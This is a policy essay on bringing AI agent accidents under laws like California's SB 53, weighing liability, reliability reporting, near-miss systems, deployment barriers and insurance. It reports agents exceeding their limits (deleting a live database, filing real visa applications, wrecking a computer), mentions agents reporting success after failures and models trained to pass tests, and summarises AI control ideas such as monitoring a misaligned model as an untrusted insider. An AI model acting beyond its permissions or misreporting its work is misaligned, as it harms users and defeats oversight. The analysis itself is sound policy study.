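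Choi did not conclude that software companies should escape liability. Car crashes are inevitable too, and courts asked how much a car's design had added to the harm. Tests for dangerous knowledge can't prove that a model lacks it either, yet SB 53 covers weapons.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to prove that their models are safe. They must publish their methods and results for the listed risks, and they could do the same for accidents. The objection does hold against a law that required developers to prove an extremely low accident rate, since nobody could prove that for a general-purpose agent working in unfamiliar offices.

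### Laws that already apply

Both sides of the argument about existing law can draw on a 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues. They complain that AI policy usually assumes the systems work. Fears about misuse or loss of control, for example, are about AI that works well. The researchers reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, and describe cases such as a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. Today's models can do much of what they dismissed as premature to worry about. But their complaint still fits the American frontier laws, which mainly address what a model can do and contain little about how it fails.

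Their remedy, however, is mostly to use existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. They also point to product liability, warranties and industry regulators. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that most high-risk sectors have heavy regulation that applies whether or not a company uses AI.

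Much of this law binds deployers or applies only after someone has suffered harm, and its outcomes can be hard to predict. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) still treats it as a critical question whether developers and deployers should be liable when an agent causes harm.

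Existing law also covers most of what is on SB 53's list. Murder, theft, extortion and hacking were all crimes before 2025. Those laws mostly punish people after the harm is done, and SB 53 added a duty to consider the risks in advance. A similar duty could make sense for accidents. Existing law is a much better reason for leaving accidents out where a regulator already requires deployers to install safeguards in advance, as financial regulators do for automated trading.

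### What could pass

SB 53's history somewhat supports the view that only a narrow law could pass. An early version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it. Senator Scott Wiener later added safety duties for developers without bringing back SB 1047's liability for harm. MultiState reports that he ended one message announcing the changes with an assurance that there would be no liability. Several business groups still opposed the bill or asked for amendments.

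The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what legislators then changed to address the opposition. Among other things, they:

- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm

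The committee's list does not mention accidents. The committee had approved the bill 10–0 in July, when the testing duty still referred to malfunctions. In the parts of their letter that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for changes such as smaller penalties and better protection for trade secrets, but did not ask legislators to remove accidents. The record shows that opponents got a narrower bill, but not that the bill would have failed if it had covered accidents.

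Legislators in California and New York had also passed bills broad enough to cover some accidents, but governors stopped or renegotiated them. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored high-risk deployments gives little reason to exclude an agent that runs a power grid.

Supporters of SB 53 defended its scope by citing the size of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that the bill addressed "a particular subset of the risks", the catastrophic ones. A press release from Wiener's office quoted the working group's finding that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown. An accident that killed 60 people would seem to be catastrophic too.

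A narrow law is probably better than none, and a legislator who feared losing SB 53 could sensibly have left accidents for later. But this is a reason to deal with weapons first, and it weakens once the first law has passed.

### One defect in thousands of companies

What may be the best argument for covering accidents comes from the committee itself, which warned that widespread use of a few frontier models could leave sectors such as healthcare and finance vulnerable if one of those models had a flaw or bug. The companies using the model cannot inspect it, and a financial regulator might not hear about the same failure in hospitals, so the developer is most likely to see the pattern.

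The best answer is that deployers do not need to inspect a model to protect themselves from it. An account that can't delete files prevents every kind of mistaken deletion, including kinds that the developer has never noticed. It may also be cheaper. Suppose the developer could correct a fault for $5 million, while each company could restrict its agent's account for $500:

| Companies using the model | Cost of restricting every account | Cost of correcting the model |
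|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50,000 | $25 million | $5 million |

With 50,000 customers, correcting the model is far cheaper. The restrictions would prevent other accidents as well, so they could still be worth the money. But many companies would not get around to installing them, and some agents need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. For example, a grid agent must be able to cut power in an emergency.

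Narayanan and Kapoor consider an extreme case in which one agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They accept that this is possible, but they think such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and they favour decentralisation. Having more suppliers would make the worst accident smaller, but it would not necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose 30,000 companies are divided equally among three models, and each model independently has a 1% chance per year of a defect that harms all its users. The chance of at least one defect in a year is about 3%, and each defect harms 10,000 companies. With 30 models, each defect harms only 1,000 companies, but the chance of at least one rises to about 26%. In both cases, defects harm an average of 300 companies a year.

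Avoiding one enormous failure may still be very valuable, since a society can recover more easily from several small ones. But most agents depend on very few model families, so this protection is a long way off.

Adding accidents to SB 53's list would not cover every shared defect. The law counts harm from a single incident, and 5,000 separate losses over a year might not count as one incident even if they had the same cause. The argument about shared defects mainly supports requiring developers to look for errors that recur across their customers, and does not support holding them responsible for every customer's badly chosen password.

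### Protection as a side effect

Safeguards against misuse and misalignment could prevent some accidents without any new duty. How much they help depends on whether they respond to an agent's actions or to the reasons behind them.

| Safeguard | Main purpose | Effect on an honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Prevent misuse | Little, because the request is harmless |
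| Monitoring for users with bad intentions | Prevent misuse | Little, because the user has none |
| Protecting the model from theft | Prevent misuse | None |
| Limiting what the agent can reach | Contain a misaligned model | Large, if the limits cover the system at risk |
| Monitoring the agent's actions | Contain a misaligned model | Large, if the monitor looks for damage as well as deception |
| Releasing the model in stages | Find problems early | Moderate, if the developer counts ordinary errors |

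Shah and colleagues propose containing a misaligned model by treating it as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and close monitoring. The restrictions work the same way whether the agent is scheming or confused. They also want overseers to learn everything a model knew when it produced an output, so that it cannot hide a harmful plan. They acknowledge that this would not help with a side effect the model did not know about. In the payroll case, the overseers would learn only that the model believed nobody needed the folder.

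Tests for dangerous abilities could even lead developers to put safeguards on the wrong models. Under DeepMind's approach to misuse, a less capable model may need no extra protections. But less capable models tend to make more mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, so the models most prone to accidents could have the fewest protections.

Staged release helps catch accidents only if someone is looking for them. A team that spends a month watching for questions about pathogens could easily miss that agents had deleted a few hundred folders, especially if the agents reported success each time.

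The overlap is probably greatest when the developer uses its model internally, which SB 53 also covers, because the developer then controls both the model and the accounts. It has much less control at a customer's company. When an agent running on an Anthropic model deleted PocketOS's database, Anthropic's framework already addressed sabotage, but the agent was apparently not sabotaging anything, and the key it used belonged to the customer.

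## Ways to bring accidents under a duty

To cover accidents, a legislature could widen the definition of catastrophic risk, make developers publish how often their models fail, or collect incident reports. It could also set conditions for dangerous uses, or make companies pay for harm even if they were not careless. These options differ in who has to act, what evidence they require, what they cost, and whether they would have changed the grid accident, in which an agent relying on a frozen data feed caused a blackout that killed 60 people.

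### Removing the list of causes

The simplest change would be to delete the list of causes from the definition of catastrophic risk in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law would then cover any single foreseeable incident in which a frontier model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Large developers would have to explain how they assess such risks and summarise the results when they release a model. The grid accident would qualify because of the deaths.

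So would many events that are not agent accidents:

- A coding agent makes a mistake in a hospital group's dosing program, an engineer approves the code, and 60 patients are seriously injured overnight.
- A chatbot wrongly confirms the load calculations for a temporary stand at a stadium, and the stand collapses.
- Someone builds a conventional bomb with a model's help. SB 53 currently lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

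Opponents can call an outcome-based definition unbounded because a developer can finish checking a list of three causes, but it can't check every industry in which someone might rely on its model. SB 53 would still exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Those limits would help in a dispute after an accident, but a developer could not use them beforehand to judge whether it had looked hard enough.

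The objection is much stronger against a duty to prevent every such harm than against SB 53, which mostly requires developers to describe and publish what they do. A developer could meet a disclosure duty today by explaining which industries it had considered, what it had tested and what it had left out. This would mainly take staff time.

A legislature could also keep the list and add, as a fourth cause, an error a model makes while taking actions that no person has individually approved. That would cover the grid agent but not the dosing program, the stadium or the bomb. Either change might have led the developer to test how its model behaves when data stops updating, but neither would have required the developer to fix any problems it found.

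A stronger option is a duty of care, which senators were debating in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is more practical than asking developers to prove that accidents will not happen, because they can document reasonable steps today. Whether the duty would help with accidents depends on how the senators define harm.

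### Publishing reliability results

SB 53 already makes developers publish the languages a new model supports and the kinds of output it can produce, but not how often it fails. A legislature could also require reliability results: how many tests the developer ran, how many serious errors the model made, and whether its stated confidence was lower when it was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured much of this for 15 models from outside the companies that made them, so the developers could do it too.

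A useful result would be specific. Suppose a developer builds 3,000 simulated control rooms, freezes the data feed in each, and reports that the model acted on old figures in 240 of them, or 8%. A power company that read this would know it needed its own check on the feed.

Building 3,000 control rooms would cost $1.5 million, assuming each takes half a day's work at $1,000 a day, while 3,000 test runs at $5 each would cost only $15,000. Software could generate the rooms more cheaply, but near-identical rooms would add little evidence.

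Developers could also train their models to pass the tests. A model might learn to check the timestamp on each figure, which is a real improvement, but still not notice when a feed freezes and keeps marking old figures with the current time. Outside testers with private tests would reduce this problem. Developers would also need a shared definition of a serious error, since a company that recorded the blackout as a completed task would not report it.

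Standards bodies could supply such definitions, but their work on agents has mostly concerned other things. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, began a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that a lack of confidence in agents' reliability could hold back their adoption. But the planned research covers agents' security and identity, and NIST's first two requests for comment were about security and how agents prove who they are and what they may do. Standards on those subjects would make it easier to restrict an agent's account, but they would not give companies a common way to count errors.

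The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and has a similar limitation. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its AI systems, but it sets no maximum error rate, so a company could be certified and still use an unreliable agent.

### What investigators need to find a cause

Incident reports are useful only if they contain enough to show why an agent failed. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked his agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent carried on and changed the system until the computer was unusable. Ezell and colleagues mention this case in explaining why investigators need to know what tools an agent had. They divide an agent's own errors into four stages, which for the grid agent might look like this:

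| Stage | Possible error | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | It overlooked a warning that the data was old | The warning is in the agent's input but never appears in its reasoning |
| Understanding | It thought the warning was about a different line | Its reasoning mentions the wrong line |
| Decision | It did not consider asking the engineer | It goes straight from the problem to the power cut |
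| Action | It planned a small cut but ordered a larger one | The command does not match the plan |

If the warning never reached the agent, the fault probably lies in the feed or the software that connects it to the model. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its actions, so investigators would also want to rerun the agent.

Accident investigators need the exact version of the model and its settings, a list of recent changes, and all inputs and outputs for each part of the system. They also need to know which tools the agent could use, how it got access to them, and the state of those tools before and after the accident. Ezell and colleagues suggest leaving private material out of the initial report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask for them. Recording the model version in every report would also help a regulator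 notice the same fault at different companies.

Logs cost money to store and often contain personal information, so companies delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer where an accident could be more severe. Thirty days is too short for some accidents. If an agent deletes a folder that a company opens once a year, the logs could be erased up to eleven months before anyone looks for them.

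### Learning from near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

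The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

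The system has received more than two million reports and issued many warnings about confusing procedures, charts and equipment. Flying has become far safer since 1976, although nobody can separate the effect of the reports from that of better aircraft and training. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

A similar system might have prevented the grid accident. Suppose that three months earlier an engineer at another power company had stopped an agent about to cut supply because of a frozen feed. Since no harm occurred, even the EU's rules, which cover serious incidents whatever their cause, would not have required a report. With a report, the developer could have warned every power company using its model.

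An agent's near miss may be only a blocked command that nobody reads, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it. But software can search the logs for blocked commands, which would produce reports without anyone having to admit a mistake.

A duty to report near misses could produce far too many reports. If agents do 100 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 is a near miss, there will be 365,000 near misses a year, more than three times the number of reports the aviation system receives. Companies could report near misses individually where an agent controls something like a power grid, and submit only totals for the rest.

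### American proposals for incident reporting

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. It covers some accidents because it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The limits can be implicit, and an incident can count whether or not the agent knew about them. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, because nobody wanted a task in a test copy to touch live data.

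The grid accident probably wouldn't count, because the company had authorised the agent to cut supply and the agent broke no limit. If the agent had misread the load and so made a larger cut than it was allowed to, the accident could count. The definition therefore covers many errors but not those an agent makes within its permissions, which can be just as deadly.

One advantage of this approach is that a company can report an event before anyone has decided what the agent knew. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. It may have mistaken the real form for the practice one, or noticed the difference and carried on. Either way,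 Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a control incident.

Hoefer also warns that a candid report could be very useful to someone suing the company. Aviation deals with this partly by giving investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI incidents would leave victims free to sue without treating every honest report as an admission of fault.

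No such board exists for AI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill from November that would create one for cyber and AI incidents. Such a body can be fragile. The government dismissed the members of an earlier one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in January 2025 while they were investigating a major Chinese hacking campaign. A new board would need secure funding and the power to demand logs.

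Other proposals would collect different information. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Those reports would reveal little about mistakes. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses, events that could have caused harm, as incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers malfunctions as well as misuse and lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

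Reports from frontier developers alone would also miss many agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents built on open models, which anyone can download and run, urgently need independent incident reporting. Such an agent may have no developer monitoring it, so reports would have to come from deployers or people it has harmed. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a legislature could extend that to any serious accident.

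### Conditions for dangerous uses

A regulator could require companies to install specified barriers before letting an agent control certain systems, instead of waiting for reports. The developer would state the conditions under which it had tested the model and how the model behaves when something blocks it. The deployer would install the barriers, test them and keep to the developer's conditions. One named person at the deployer should then sign for the whole system, because otherwise each company could assume the other had checked the data feed.

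For the grid agent, the most useful condition would be a separate program that checks whether the readings are changing. The load on a power line fluctuates constantly, so a feed that shows exactly the same figures for several minutes has probably frozen, even if its timestamps are current. When that happened, the program would block the agent's commands and call an engineer. This check is cheap and doesn't rely on the model to detect the fault. Of the five approaches, it is the most likely to have prevented the blackout.

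Industrial engineers already match the evidence for a safeguard to the danger. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels for safeguards that operate only occasionally. By the 3/*n* rule, the number of tests without a failure needed to support each level with 95% confidence is:

| Level | Maximum failure rate when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
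| 1 | One in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | One in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | One in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | One in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed the safeguard and how they maintain it, so passing the tests would not be enough. Still, a company could realistically run 3,000 tests on a program that detects frozen data. It would be much harder to show that a language model makes the right decision in 999 out of 1,000 emergencies, since nobody can list the emergencies in advance.

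Meeting these conditions would cost more than providing test results or reports, because a small power company might have to hire engineers to build and test the barriers. A barrier would also sometimes block a cut that the grid needed.

A regulator would also have to decide which uses are dangerous. A job's name is a poor guide, so the rule should depend on what the agent's account allows it to do, such as cut power to more than 10,000 homes. PocketOS would fall below any sensible threshold of this kind, so the rule would not help most companies that lose data.

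No American proposal goes this far for private companies. The federal *Key Practices* recommend giving agents only the access they need and building ways to stop them quickly, but following them is voluntary. DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers have proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Starting there would be sensible, because agencies could test the conditions before anyone imposed them on power companies.

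### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. A legislature could make deployers and developers share this liability and require them to carry insurance so they could afford to pay. They would have to prove only that they had insurance, not that an agent was safe, and the insurer would decide what evidence to ask for.

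This would be valuable where an error causes large losses but nobody was negligent, such as when a feed gave false times that would have fooled a careful operator. It would also strengthen the developer's incentive in the earlier example, where a $5 million repair would have saved 5,000 companies $100 million. If the developer had to pay even half of those losses, the repair would be worth making. But if developers paid for everything, deployers would have less reason to restrict accounts and keep backups, so the law would have to leave them some of the losses.

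Pricing the insurance is the hardest part. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a one in 1,000 chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about ten claims a year, or $10 million. More than 20 claims would be very unusual, so the insurer could charge each company a little over $1,000 a year and keep a modest reserve.

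Now suppose the only danger is a defect in a model they all use, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that it causes all 10,000 losses at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will usually pay nothing and might one day owe $10 billion. Experience would be of little help in setting the price. After ten years without a claim, the insurer could say with 95% confidence only that the annual chance was below 26%:

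(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A premium for $1 million of cover based on that limit would be about $260,000 per company, compared with $1,000 if the chance were really one in 1,000. No company would pay the higher premium, and an insurer that charged the lower one could go bankrupt.

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem and solved part of it with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear plant must buy a fixed amount of insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to a limit, now more than $150 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims generally don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

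A fund for AI would spread the cost among far fewer companies, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. Victims or the government would bear any losses above the fund's limit. A limited fund could have paid the families of the 60 people who died in the blackout, but it would have prevented the blackout only if an insurer had thought to require a check on the data feed.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents liable, under both civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents. The grid agent's error involved no hacking, so it is not the kind of harm the bill targets. Criminal penalties would also be a poor response to an honest error, since they would give staff a strong reason to hide it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability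 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### What companies could demonstrate now

| Approach | Evidence it asks for | Possible today? | Likely effect on the grid accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition without causes | An account of the risks the developer considered and tested | Yes, for disclosure; no, for a promise to prevent them all | The developer might have tested a frozen feed |
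| Reliability results | Numbers of tests and errors | Yes | A warning, if the power company read it |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Logs and an analysis of the cause | Yes, if companies keep the logs | Prevention only if an earlier near miss had revealed the fault |
| Deployment conditions | Tested barriers and the developer's stated limits | Mostly | Probably prevention |
| Strict liability and insurance | Proof of insurance | Yes, for limited sums | Compensation, and perhaps a check that the insurer required |

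Requirements to disclose reliability results and report incidents are the easiest to justify, because companies would have to share what they find but would not have to reach a particular error rate. Deployment conditions would demand more of companies, but they are justified where one command can endanger many people. Insurance for the largest shared losses would require a premium that nobody can calculate yet.

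### The case for doing nothing new

The best reason to wait is that agents have not yet caused a well-documented disaster by mistake, and existing law covers much of what would go wrong. A power company that ignored the existing rule on checking its data might ignore a new one too, so stricter enforcement could achieve more than another statute. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans in Congress similarly complain that the federal government isn't enforcing the laws it has.

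New duties could also do harm. If an agent would prevent ten blackouts for every one it caused, a rule that delayed its use by two years would lead to more deaths. Rules that suit today's agents may not suit those of 2028. Staff who write accident reports may also have less time to test whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Europe's incident reports and new product liability rules will soon provide some evidence about what works, which other governments could learn from at little cost.

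Congress may not act soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

These are good reasons not to impose strict liability or detailed conditions on every agent. They are much weaker reasons not to require incident reporting, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. Companies that delete their logs after 30 days will know little more about their agents' mistakes in five years than they do now. A legislature could require reports of serious accidents and near misses for five years and let the duty expire unless it votes to renew it. If the reports showed that agents rarely endangered anyone, the legislature would have little reason to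 renew the duty.
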